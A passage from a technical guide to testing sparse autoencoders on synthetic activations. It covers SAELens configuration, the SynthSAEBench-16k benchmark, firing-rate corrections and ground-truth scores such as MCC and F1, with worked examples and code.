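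For small tests, SAELens also accepts a full correlation matrix. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the guide to these tools, shows how to generate one by choosing the share of feature pairs that are uncorrelated, the share of the remaining pairs that are positively correlated, and the range of correlation strengths.

### Correcting the firing rates

Adding correlation doesn't change how often each feature fires, but adding hierarchy makes child features fire less often. A child sampled at 0.04 whose parent fires at 0.2 would fire in only 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 of samples, because gating turns the child off whenever its parent is off. An experiment that added hierarchy without accounting for this would also be testing the effect of much rarer features.

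Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compensate by sampling children more often than their target rates. To offset gating, they divide by the parent's rate. To offset exclusion, they multiply by one plus the number of siblings expected to compete when the parent fires:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{p_{\text{parent}}} \left( 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}} \right)$$

Suppose that each of the four dog breeds should fire in 0.04 of all samples. The parent feature "dog" fires in 0.2 of samples, so dividing by its rate raises each breed's sampling rate to 0.2, the rate in the example above. Without exclusion, each breed would then fire at the intended rate, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With exclusion, only one breed can stay active in a sample. When "dog" fires, at least one breed passes its threshold with probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. Each of the four is equally likely to be the one kept, so each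 fires with probability 0.148 when "dog" does. Multiplying by the parent's rate gives 0.030, about a quarter below the intended 0.04.

The remaining factor is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which raises the sampling rate to 0.32. At least one breed now passes with probability $1 - 0.68^4 = 0.786$, and each breed fires in 3.9% of all samples.

| Correction applied | Sampling rate of each breed | Resulting firing rate |
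|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.0075 |
| For gating only | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| For gating and exclusion | 0.32 | 0.039 |
| Exact solution | 0.331 | 0.040 |

The small remaining gap arises because the formula uses the expected number of competitors instead of the probability of losing to them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the correction approximate for this reason and because it assumes that siblings fire independently and ignores interactions between levels of the tree.

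Some target rates are impossible when only one sibling can fire at a time, because the siblings' rates cannot add up to more than the parent's. If the parent's rate is 0.2, four breeds can each fire at 0.05 but not at 0.06. Decode Research warns that full compensation may be impossible with mutually exclusive children, and the standard benchmark model seems to reach this limit often. Apart from some rescaling, its rates fall with the square root of a feature's position in a list, and the trees take features from the top of the list downward. A child four times further down than its parent therefore has about half the parent's rate, and the rates of four such children would add up to twice the parent's. Instead, one of them fires whenever the parent does, and each gets a quarter of the parent's rate. An experimenter should therefore measure the rates on a large sampled batch rather than trust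 the configured ones.

### The SynthSAEBench-16k model

SynthSAEBench-16k is one fixed setting of this generator, published so that different SAE designs can be tested on the same data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted a model hard enough to produce realistic behaviour but quick to run.

| Property | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | A compromise between scale and sampling speed |
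| Dimensions | 768 | The width of Pythia-160M |
| Directions | Random, then 100 steps of pushing apart | Fewer accidental overlaps |
| Firing rates | Zipfian with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 | Concepts in natural data follow power laws |
| Mean strength | 5.0 for the most frequent feature, falling evenly to 4.0 for the rarest | Together with the rates, gives activations about as long as Pythia-160M's |
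| Spread of strength | Standard deviation for each feature drawn as the absolute value of a normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 | Real features probably differ in how much they vary |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root | Related concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle" |
| Exclusion | All siblings | One animal cannot be two breeds |
| Parent scaling and rate correction | On | Strengths follow the parent's; rates stay near their targets |
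| Correlation | Rank 25, scale 0.1 | Weak dependencies beyond those in the trees |
| Bias | Norm of 10 | A constant offset in every activation |

A Zipfian distribution, the pattern that word frequencies follow in texts, makes a few features common and most rare. In this model, the most common feature fires in 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000.

Each full tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so 128 trees should hold 10,880, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 10,884. The other 5,500 or so features belong to no tree. Chanin confusingly labels the tree levels L0 to L3, where L0 means the roots, not the number of active features.

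That number, the true L0, is about 34. It results from the firing rates after gating and exclusion and was not set directly. For the 4,096 most frequent features alone, it is about 25.

The recommended SAE for this model has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. A commenter on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post about an AI system that designed SAEs for this benchmark, asked why decoder directions stayed misaligned even when latents fired at nearly the right times, and whether the SAEs had 16,000 latents. The reply was that they had 4,096, because SAEs on language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. This choice is realistic, but it makes a perfect score for the whole dictionary impossible, and the narrow width affects every result. Training a second SAE with as many latents as features helps show whether a design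 fails because of the width or something else, such as correlation.

Generation speed determined the number of features. On one H100 GPU, the generator produced about 600,000 samples per second for models with under 1,000 features, 300,000 for models with 16,384, and 7,000 for models with a million. Generating the 200 million samples for a recommended training run therefore takes about 11 minutes with 16,384 features and about eight hours with a million.

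The other settings are less well justified. The activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, roughly as in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, but many combinations of rates, strengths and trees could give the same length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the overlap to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features Gemma-2-2B has. They say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the overlap to match a language model. The benchmark uses one plausible combination of settings, so its ranking of SAE designs needs checking with others.

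### Starting from an independent control

A comparison that changes one factor is easiest to interpret if it starts with no structure beyond what the test needs. *Feature hedging* uses a nearly minimal control: two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1, no bias, and independent firing at rates of 0.25 and 0.2. If an error appears only after the features become correlated, the correlation must have caused it.

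For larger tests, `SyntheticModelConfig` in SAELens collects all the settings. The code below defines an independent control and two variants, each with one structure added.

```python
from sae_lens.synthetic import (
    SyntheticModel, SyntheticModelConfig, ZipfianFiringProbabilityConfig,
    OrthogonalizationConfig, ConstantMagnitudeConfig,
    LowRankCorrelationConfig, HierarchyConfig,
)

zipf = ZipfianFiringProbabilityConfig(
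    max_prob=0.4, min_prob=5e-4, exponent=0.5)

base = dict(
    seed=42,
    bias=0.0,
    hidden_dim=768,
    num_features=16_384,
    firing_probability=zipf,
    mean_firing_magnitudes=ConstantMagnitudeConfig(value=4.5),
    std_firing_magnitudes=ConstantMagnitudeConfig(value=0.5),
    orthogonalization=OrthogonalizationConfig(num_steps=100, lr=3e-4),
)

control = SyntheticModel(SyntheticModelConfig(**base))

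correlated = SyntheticModel(SyntheticModelConfig(
    **base,
    correlation=LowRankCorrelationConfig(rank=25, correlation_scale=0.1)))

gated = SyntheticModel(SyntheticModelConfig(
    **base,
    hierarchy=HierarchyConfig(
        branching_factor=4, max_depth=3, total_root_nodes=128,
        compensate_probabilities=True,
        mutually_exclusive_portion=0.0,
        scale_children_by_parent=False)))
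```

Setting `mutually_exclusive_portion` to 1.0 in the last variant adds exclusion, and this version should be compared with the gated model, not the control. Setting `scale_children_by_parent` to `True` then adds parent scaling. For structures the library does not offer, such as exclusion between features without a common parent, the experimenter can write a function that changes the coefficients before the generator adds up the directions. Decode Research says the tools are in beta and their interface may change, so a study should record which version of SAELens it used.

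One can also start from the full benchmark and remove one structure at a time. The results may differ from those of adding each structure to the control. If correlation hurts performance only when hierarchy is also present, adding correlation alone to the control has no effect, but removing it from the full benchmark improves performance. Running both tests shows whether the structures interact.

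### What to hold fixed

Rates come first, because a rare feature gives an SAE fewer chances to learn it. The corrections above are only approximate, so the safest method is to generate the structured data, measure how often each feature really fires, and give those rates to an independent control:

```python
import torch
from sae_lens.synthetic import (
    ActivationGenerator, FeatureDictionary,
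    HierarchyNode, hierarchy_modifier,
)

directions = FeatureDictionary(num_features=5, hidden_dim=32)
tree = HierarchyNode.from_dict({0: {1: {}, 2: {}, 3: {}, 4: {}}})

gated = ActivationGenerator(
    num_features=5,
    firing_probabilities=torch.ones(5) * 0.2,
    modify_activations=hierarchy_modifier(tree),
)
rates = (gated.sample(batch_size=1_000_000) > 0).float().mean(dim=0)
control = ActivationGenerator(num_features=5, firing_probabilities=rates)
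```

The measured rates should be close to 0.2 for the parent and 0.04 for each child. Both generators use the same directions and, at these rates, average 0.36 active features per sample. But in the control, the parent is inactive in 80% of the samples where a given child fires.

Matching the rates also matches the true L0, which is their sum, but not how much the number of active features varies from sample to sample. Positive correlation, for example, produces more samples with very many or very few active features. That variation is part of the structure, so no control can remove it.

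The SAE's L0 must also suit the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiplied all firing rates by a factor, they multiplied the SAE's target of 25 active latents by the same factor. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, this only requires changing $k$. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, they adjusted the penalty weight automatically during training, raising it when too many latents were active and lowering it when too few were.

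The length of the activations matters for a related reason. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the average squared length is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\|a\|^2 \approx \sum_i p_i(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2) + \|b\|^2$$

Ignoring the rare draws that ReLU cuts off, activations are longer on average when features are more frequent or stronger, or when the bias is larger. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared error by four but the L1 penalty only by two, which has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. When two data sets differ in average activation length, the experimenter can rescale one of them, except in a test of the bias, where rescaling to compensate for the bias would shrink the features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the features unchanged in its bias test and changes a single entry of the bias. It then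 describes each data set by the ratio of the size of the mean activation to the size of the variation around it, which runs from about 1 to 50.

The comparison should hold fixed the number of latents, the training samples, the batch size and the learning rate, and repeat the run with several seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs per setting in their main experiment, but all on one synthetic model, so the spread in their results reflects random variation in training but not in the directions and trees the generator drew. Regenerating the synthetic model with a few different seeds would cover both.

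### Mistakes that change two structures at once

Several of these mistakes are easy to make with the default tools, and some occur in published experiments.

- Adding hierarchy without rate correction makes the children rarer. In the dog example, each breed would fire about five times less often than intended.
- Using rate correction when all features have the same target rate makes a child fire every time its parent does, unless exclusion intervenes. The test then measures features that are impossible to tell apart by when they fire. Decode Research accordingly suggests the correction only for Zipfian rates.
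- Adding correlation to a model that already has trees shifts the rates, because the correction assumes that siblings fire independently.
- Raising the rank also strengthens the correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the rank from 1 to 100 at a fixed scale and assumed that the strength stayed the same. By their formula, however, a typical entry of the correlation matrix has size $s^2\sqrt{r}$, which grows tenfold over that range. Quadrupling the rank while holding the strength fixed requires multiplying the scale by about 0.71.
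- Increasing the spread of strengths can lower the firing rates. In one published sweep the standard deviation goes up to 10, with mean strengths of 4 to 5. For a feature with a mean of 4.5, ReLU then turns a third of all firings into zeros, and the remaining ones have an average strength of 9.9.
- Making trees deeper can change their shape and number of members. A published variant with two children per parent and six levels below the root puts 16,256 features into trees, 99% of the total instead of 66%. It tests depth, branching and the share of hierarchical features together.
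- Reducing the number of dimensions to increase overlap also shrinks the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the training length for this, multiplying the number of samples by $(D/768)^{0.6}$, which gives about 103 million samples at 256 dimensions and 303 million at 1,536. The example in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's documentation keeps 200 million throughout.
- Rebuilding the benchmark from code may change the bias. The paper gives it a norm of 10, while the documentation sets `bias=0.5`. If that were the size of each entry, the norm would be 13.9 at 768 dimensions and would grow with the number of dimensions. Loading the published model avoids the question for the standard benchmark, but custom versions need a measurement.
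- Activating exactly the same number of features in every sample introduces a weak form of exclusion. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* activates exactly 5 of 100 features each time, so the presence of one makes every other slightly less likely, with a correlation of about −0.01. The larger effect is on the comparison between designs, since a TopK SAE with $k = 5$ then has the right number of latents on every sample. With independent firing at the same rates, the number of active features would have a standard deviation of about 2.2.

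## Scoring an autoencoder against known features

The generator provides the true feature directions and a list of which features fired in each sample. The experimenter can compare the true directions with the SAE's decoder directions, and the list with the activity of the SAE's latents. The resulting scores often disagree, and the reasons are easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

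### Three features and three latents

Suppose three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space, so they don't overlap. Feature 1 always fires alone, with strength 4. Feature 3 fires with strength 3. Feature 2 fires with strength 4, but only when feature 3 does.

The SAE has three latents and no biases. Latents A and B share the decoder direction (1, 0, 0), and each outputs half of feature 1's strength, so B duplicates A. Latent C has the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6), a mixture of features 2 and 3, and outputs the length of the activation along that direction. Ten samples give the following results:

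| Samples | Active features | Activation | A | B | C | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | (4, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | (0, 4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (0, 4, 3) | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | (0, 1.44, 1.08) | 5.76 |
| 2 | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the mean activation:

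$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|a\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}[a]\|_2^2}$$

The mean squared error in the example is 2 × 5.76 / 10 = 1.152. The activations have a mean squared length of 13.2, and their mean, (1.6, 0.8, 1.2), has a squared length of 4.64, so their variance is 13.2 − 4.64 = 8.56. The explained variance is 1 − 1.152/8.56 = 0.87. Without subtracting the mean, it would be 0.91, and a large constant offset in the data would then raise it much further.

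The formula contains no feature directions, so a high score does not show that the SAE recovered the features. The formula also gives little weight to rare features. An SAE that missed the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench-16k would lose roughly a hundred-thousandth of the variance.

A related score, shrinkage, is the ratio of the output's length to the input's length. It is 0.6 in the two samples where feature 3 fires alone and 1 in every other sample where a feature fires. Decode Research includes it because L1 penalties tend to push it below 1.

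### Matching decoder directions to features

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the decoder directions $w_j$ align with the true directions $d_i$. Despite its name, it uses cosine similarities, not correlations. Each latent gets at most one feature, and each feature at most one latent:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{matching}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and all directions have length 1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the matching with the largest total without trying every possibility. These are the similarities in the example:

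| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The highest total is 1.8, which comes from pairing A with feature 1, C with feature 2, and B with the leftover feature 3. The last pair adds 0. The MCC is 1.8/3 = 0.60.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a more lenient score, which takes each feature's similarity to its nearest latent even if another feature has the same nearest latent. Latent C therefore counts for two features, and the similarities are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, with an average of 0.80. The share of features counted as recovered depends on the similarity threshold. Two of the three features pass at 0.7 and only one at 0.9.

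MCC has several blind spots:

- It ignores the encoder. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would ruin the reconstruction but leave MCC unchanged, because the set of directions is the same.
- It ignores the sign of a similarity. A latent could fire when a feature is absent and subtract that feature from a constant offset. Its direction would be exactly opposite to the feature's, and MCC would give it full marks.
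- It averages over the smaller of the two sets. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, the 12,288 unmatched features cost nothing. With more latents than features, the surplus latents cost nothing, however poor they are.

Uniqueness is meant to detect duplicate latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign each latent the feature closest to its decoder direction, then divide the number of different features assigned by the number of latents. In the example, A and B both get feature 1 and C gets feature 2, so uniqueness is 2/3. The score doesn't depend on how close the matches are. Low uniqueness also doesn't prove duplication, because two latents can share a nearest feature without being very similar to each other.

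Comparing the latents with one another is a more direct test for duplicates, and it also works on a language model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) leaves out dead latents and groups the rest so that every pair within a group has a cosine similarity above a chosen threshold. It repeats this at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 because the duplicate count depends heavily on the threshold.

### Precision, recall and F1

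Detection scores treat each latent as a yes-or-no test for one feature. Let TP be the number of samples in which both fire, FP the number in which only the latent fires, and FN the number in which only the feature fires. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

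Latents A and B both detect feature 1 without error, so each has an F1 of 1. Latent C is closest to feature 2. It fires in four samples, including both samples that contain feature 2, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. Averaged over the three latents, precision is 0.83, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89.

That last figure is high for an SAE with a duplicate latent and a mixed one. The average counts feature 1 twice and leaves out feature 3, which is not the closest match for any latent. The result also depends on how the experimenter decides which feature a latent should detect. Latent C points closer to feature 2, but it fires in exactly the samples where feature 3 fires.

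| Matching rule | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest decoder direction | Feature 1: 1.00 | Feature 1: 1.00 | Feature 2: 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Most similar firing | Feature 1: 1.00 | Feature 1: 1.00 | Feature 3: 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-to-one, as for MCC | Feature 1: 1.00 | Feature 3: 0.00 | Feature 2: 0.67 | 0.56 |

Published descriptions of F1 on SynthSAEBench differ on how latents are matched to features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match by decoder direction. In the later audit of SAEBench, Chanin describes the same score as matching each latent to its "best-correlated" feature. This may be loose wording for cosine similarity, but anyone who implements it literally will compute a different score. "Correlation" is also ambiguous. Latent C's firing correlates best with feature 3, but the strength of its output correlates better with feature 2 (0.93 against 0.85).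 A study that reports F1 should state the matching rule. If two rules give very different results, some latents probably point along one feature while responding to another.

For F1, a latent counts as firing whenever its output is above zero, so slight interference counts as a false positive even if it barely changes the reconstruction. The standard score is an average over latents, so it doesn't show which features have no detector. To identify those, the experimenter has to go through the features and find the best latent for each.

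### Dead latents

The dead-latent count is the number of latents that never fire on the evaluation samples. In the example, the count is zero, but the SAE still misrepresents two of the three features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents but had the lowest F1 of the five designs tested.

Suppose latent B died and latent A took over all of feature 1. The reconstruction, MCC and uniqueness would stay the same because a dead latent still has a decoder direction, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out. Latent B's recall would be zero and its precision undefined, so the average F1 would depend on whether the code counts B's F1 as zero or skips it.

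The count of dead latents also depends on the number of evaluation samples. A latent that fires once in a million samples will probably look dead in a test on 500,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the dead latents of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on a million samples and found that these latents still fired occasionally.

### The same scores on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish scores for SAEs with 4,096 latents, of which about 25 are active per sample. The figures are averages over five seeds:

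| SAE | Explained variance | MCC | Uniqueness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.879 |
| Standard L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.556 |

Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction but is the worst at detecting features. It scores higher than the standard L1 SAE on MCC but lower on F1, so the two ground-truth scores also rank these two methods differently.

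L0 explains part of the disagreement. Reducing it from 25 to 20 raises BatchTopK's F1 from 0.73 to 0.82 but barely changes its MCC (from 0.757 to 0.753). Extra firings lower a latent's precision, and therefore its F1, but MCC is not calculated from firings. For Matryoshka SAEs, the same reduction lowers both scores. Comparing designs at a single L0 can favour whichever one suits that value, so it is fairer to compare them at several.

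### Setting a floor

The SAE in the example has an MCC of 0.60, which is worse than chance, since three random directions in three dimensions would average roughly 0.7. Its score is this low because two of its latents represent the same feature, and only one of them can be matched to it. Random directions generally score high in small toy models. In the triangle of features in a plane, any direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.87 with one of the three features.

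The floor drops quickly as dimensions are added. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for the similarity between a random direction and its closest match among many others. For SynthSAEBench-16k, the formula gives about 0.15. Their shortcut, $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, gives 0.11, which is too low to use as a floor. In the more crowded synthetic data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature and its nearest random latent have a similarity of about 0.35.

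It is simpler to score a random decoder with the same code as the trained one:

```python
import torch
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def mcc(decoder, features):        # one direction per row
    w = torch.nn.functional.normalize(decoder, dim=1)
    d = torch.nn.functional.normalize(features, dim=1)
    sim = (w @ d.T).abs().detach().cpu().numpy()
    rows, cols = linear_sum_assignment(sim, maximize=True)
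    return sim[rows, cols].mean()

def random_floor(decoder, features):
    return mcc(torch.randn_like(decoder), features)
```

Each score needs its own random baseline. If 4,096 random latents each pick the nearest of 16,384 features, few pick the same one, so uniqueness is about 0.88. The standard L1 SAE's 0.90 is only slightly better than this, and Matching Pursuit's 0.83 is worse.

A latent that fires on every sample is a useful baseline for F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the feature's firing rate $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This baseline is 0.57 for the most common feature in SynthSAEBench-16k and 0.001 for the rarest, so the same F1 can be trivial for one feature and excellent for another. Chanin's random SAE with the right L0 is a stricter control. For explained variance, the Frozen Decoder baseline also works on synthetic data.

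*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same principle to agreement between seeds, comparing every score with that of random dictionaries. When compute was limited, training could look finished judging by reconstruction, even though the similarity between two SAEs' decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level.

### Setting a ceiling

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how well supervised probes detect the features of SynthSAEBench-16k. They trained a logistic-regression probe, a simple linear classifier, for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using two million activations labelled with the features that truly fired. The probes had a mean precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974. The best SAE in their paper had an F1 of about 0.88.

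The probes' accuracy of 0.9998 is not very informative, because these features fire in only 0.6% of samples on average. A probe that always predicted "no" would be right 99.4% of the time.

The probe F1 shows that the activations contain enough information to detect features much better than most SAEs do, but the comparison is uneven. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds for every probe and kept the one with the highest F1, whereas an SAE latent counts as firing at any value above zero. Choosing thresholds for the latents in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from this difference. The probes also cover a fixed list of features, while the SAE's average covers whichever features its latents match.

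The probes' F1 of 0.974 is a demanding reference point, but it is not an upper limit. Each probe reads one direction without accounting for which other features are active. A method that first estimates those features and subtracts them could remove some of the interference and score higher, and at least one reported SAE has scored above the probes.

An SAE of any width can in principle score an MCC of 1.0. Chanin's audit includes an artificial SAE whose decoder contains the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder returns their exact strengths, so it scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1. Training would not produce this decoder, however, because other directions reconstruct the data better when there are too few latents for all the features.

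The three-feature example shows why. Suppose an SAE has only two latents, which output the exact strengths of features 1 and 3, so feature 2 has no latent. Whenever feature 3 fires with strength 3, feature 2 has an average strength of 2. The decoder direction that minimises the squared error for the second latent is therefore proportional to (0, 0.67, 1), and its cosine similarity with feature 3 is only 0.83. The decoder direction tilts toward feature 2, even though the encoder makes no mistakes, because feature 2 has no latent of its own and tends to fire with feature 3.

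Chanin tested this on the full benchmark by training a decoder for 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths. The decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87, as Chanin reported in a comment on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. The best SAE in that post had an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84, so by this estimate its directions were already close to the best that reconstruction training allows at that width.

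The 0.87 ceiling is an informal estimate that applies only to this width, this data and a plain reconstruction loss. An SAE with a latent for every feature has no missing features to absorb, so it can score up to 1.0 unless some features always fire in fixed proportion to each other.

The right target depends on what the experimenter wants to improve. Someone comparing encoders under the same loss should measure against 0.87, since no encoder can be expected to correct the tilt. The right target is 1.0 for someone designing a new loss, because the tilt is the problem they are trying to solve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the second view, and want SAEs to recover features cleanly even when the SAEs are narrower than the model.

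### Whether a matched latent has the feature's effect

Researchers often want to use a latent to change what a model does, for example by setting it to zero to remove a feature. A close match in direction does not guarantee that this will work. Latent A in the example has a cosine similarity of 1 with feature 1 and an F1 of 1, but setting it to zero removes only half of the feature because latent B supplies the other half. Setting latent C to zero to remove feature 2 also removes feature 3.

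Synthetic activations aren't used in any further computation, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as an effect of changing one latent. A simple choice is to measure how much of each true feature remains in the reconstruction after the change. The features here are perpendicular, so projecting the reconstruction onto each true direction is enough. If they overlapped, each projection would include interference from the other features. A small network trained to use the features gives a more realistic test, because its output shows whether the change had the intended effect.

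A small, self-published experiment trained L1 and TopK SAEs on a reproduction of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with three seeds per setting, then switched latents off or amplified them to measure the effect. The cosine similarity between a latent and its matched feature correlated at 0.66 with how specific the effect was. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of 22 matched latents never fired when their feature appeared alone, including one with a cosine similarity of 0.92. In the best setting, a TopK SAE with four active latents, 2 of 22 never fired.

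These numbers come from one toy model and need replication. They also show a failure of detection more than a separate causal failure, since a latent that does not fire has no effect to test. Measuring recall on samples that contain only one feature would reveal the problem without any intervention. Ordinary recall might miss it, because the latent may still fire when its feature appears with others.

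Causal tests on real networks also need baselines and repeated seeds. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested whether directions from 15 SAEs could reproduce a known effect inside a model trained on astronomical data. All 15 beat a random direction of the same length, which recovered 13.4% of the effect. Only two beat subtracting the average activation in one condition from the average in the other, a method that takes much less compute. Changing only the training seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the advantage a single-seed test would have shown.

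## Testing independent features and their overlap

Independent features are the easiest data for an SAE. Whether one feature fires does not depend on the others, so an SAE with enough latents gains nothing by merging features. The remaining difficulty is that feature directions overlap, and they overlap more as the number of features grows in a fixed number of dimensions.

### What theory guarantees

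*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* analyses SAEs under favourable assumptions. Features have fixed directions and non-negative strengths, and they fire so rarely that two almost never appear in the same sample. The SAE has no biases, and its loss is just the squared error, which then splits into one term per feature:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i \, \| d_i - W_{\text{dec}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} d_i) \|_2^2$$

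The weight $M_i$ is larger for features that fire often or strongly. An SAE with at least as many latents as features can use the true directions in both its encoder and decoder. If it does, and those directions barely overlap, every term is close to zero.

Other solutions can do equally well, because any SAE that reconstructs each feature correctly on its own has zero loss. The paper gives an example with four features in which the loss is about zero and no learned direction matches a feature. The approximation is also guaranteed to be accurate only when features rarely fire. Its error is at most $N^2 C p^2$, where $N$ is the number of features, $p$ is the firing rate and $C$ is the largest squared error on any sample. When one feature is active per sample on average, this bound equals $C$ and is no longer informative. The paper's synthetic data is well beyond that point, with ten active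 features per sample.

Training can also get stuck. This can happen to a TopK SAE with two latents and $k = 1$ when the data has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal weights. In one such case, latent 2 is dead and latent 1 fires for both features, with the encoder direction (1, 1) and the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5). When either feature fires with strength 1, the SAE returns (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder of latent 1 cannot reduce the loss, and latent 2 gets no training signal. The paper calls such a point a spurious partial minimum, and claims that one exists for every way an encoder can group features into shared latents.

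This claim is too strong, because the example depends on the equal weights. If feature 1 fires more often, training turns the shared latent towards it, and no resting point mixes the two features. The published proof shows only that lengthening or shortening the encoder direction doesn't help, and doesn't cover turning it. The claim does hold for two features whose directions have a positive cosine similarity, because a mixed resting point then exists whatever their weights. Overlap can therefore create bad solutions that perpendicular features of unequal frequency do not have.

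Restarting dead latents is one way to escape such a point. In the paper, doing this on Llama 3.1 8B led to a lower loss, but a lower loss does not show that the new latents correspond to real features. The theory also does not guarantee that ordinary training will reach the correct solution, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Recovering 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with a median strength of 1. In one version of the data, each feature fired in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the firing rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about three samples in a million to 6% of samples. Both versions had about 20 active features per sample.

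The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both the width and the L0 were correct. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent exceeded 0.8.

| SAE | Recovered with equal rates | Recovered with long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

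Explained variance does not reflect these differences. With equal rates, the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed rates, all four explained about 71%, although TopK found roughly five times as many features as the others.

An SAE can reach such scores with the wrong directions because the directions far outnumber the dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of the activation's squared length. By a rough calculation, 20 such subtractions in a row would explain more than 80% of the variance, even if none of the directions matched a true feature.

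On the long-tailed data, the SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. Matryoshka SAEs shifted slightly towards features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones. An SAE that recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of features would have every feature that fires in more than about 3% of samples, and these account for about 55% of all firings. The most frequent 43% account for about 99%, so the features that TopK missed hardly affect reconstruction.

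TopK's success with equal rates shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, which was not obvious beforehand. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a common rule of thumb is that it takes about $2K \ln(N/K)$ dimensions to work out which $K$ of $N$ known directions are active. Here that is about 203, twice as many as the data had. Single samples are therefore hard to decode even when the directions are known, but training can find the directions by combining evidence from many samples.

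The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK is harder to explain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes it to TopK's stricter rule, which allows exactly 20 latents on every sample and so leaves less room for alternative solutions. Alternatively, the other designs may have needed longer training or a different learning rate. Repeating the experiment with several training lengths and learning rates would help decide between these explanations.

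Of the same four designs, TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench-16k. With $k = 20$, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. These averages cover every feature, so they are not comparable with MCC scores on this benchmark.

### Measuring overlap

To compare this experiment with easier ones, we need a measure of how crowded the directions are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the mean maximum absolute cosine similarity:

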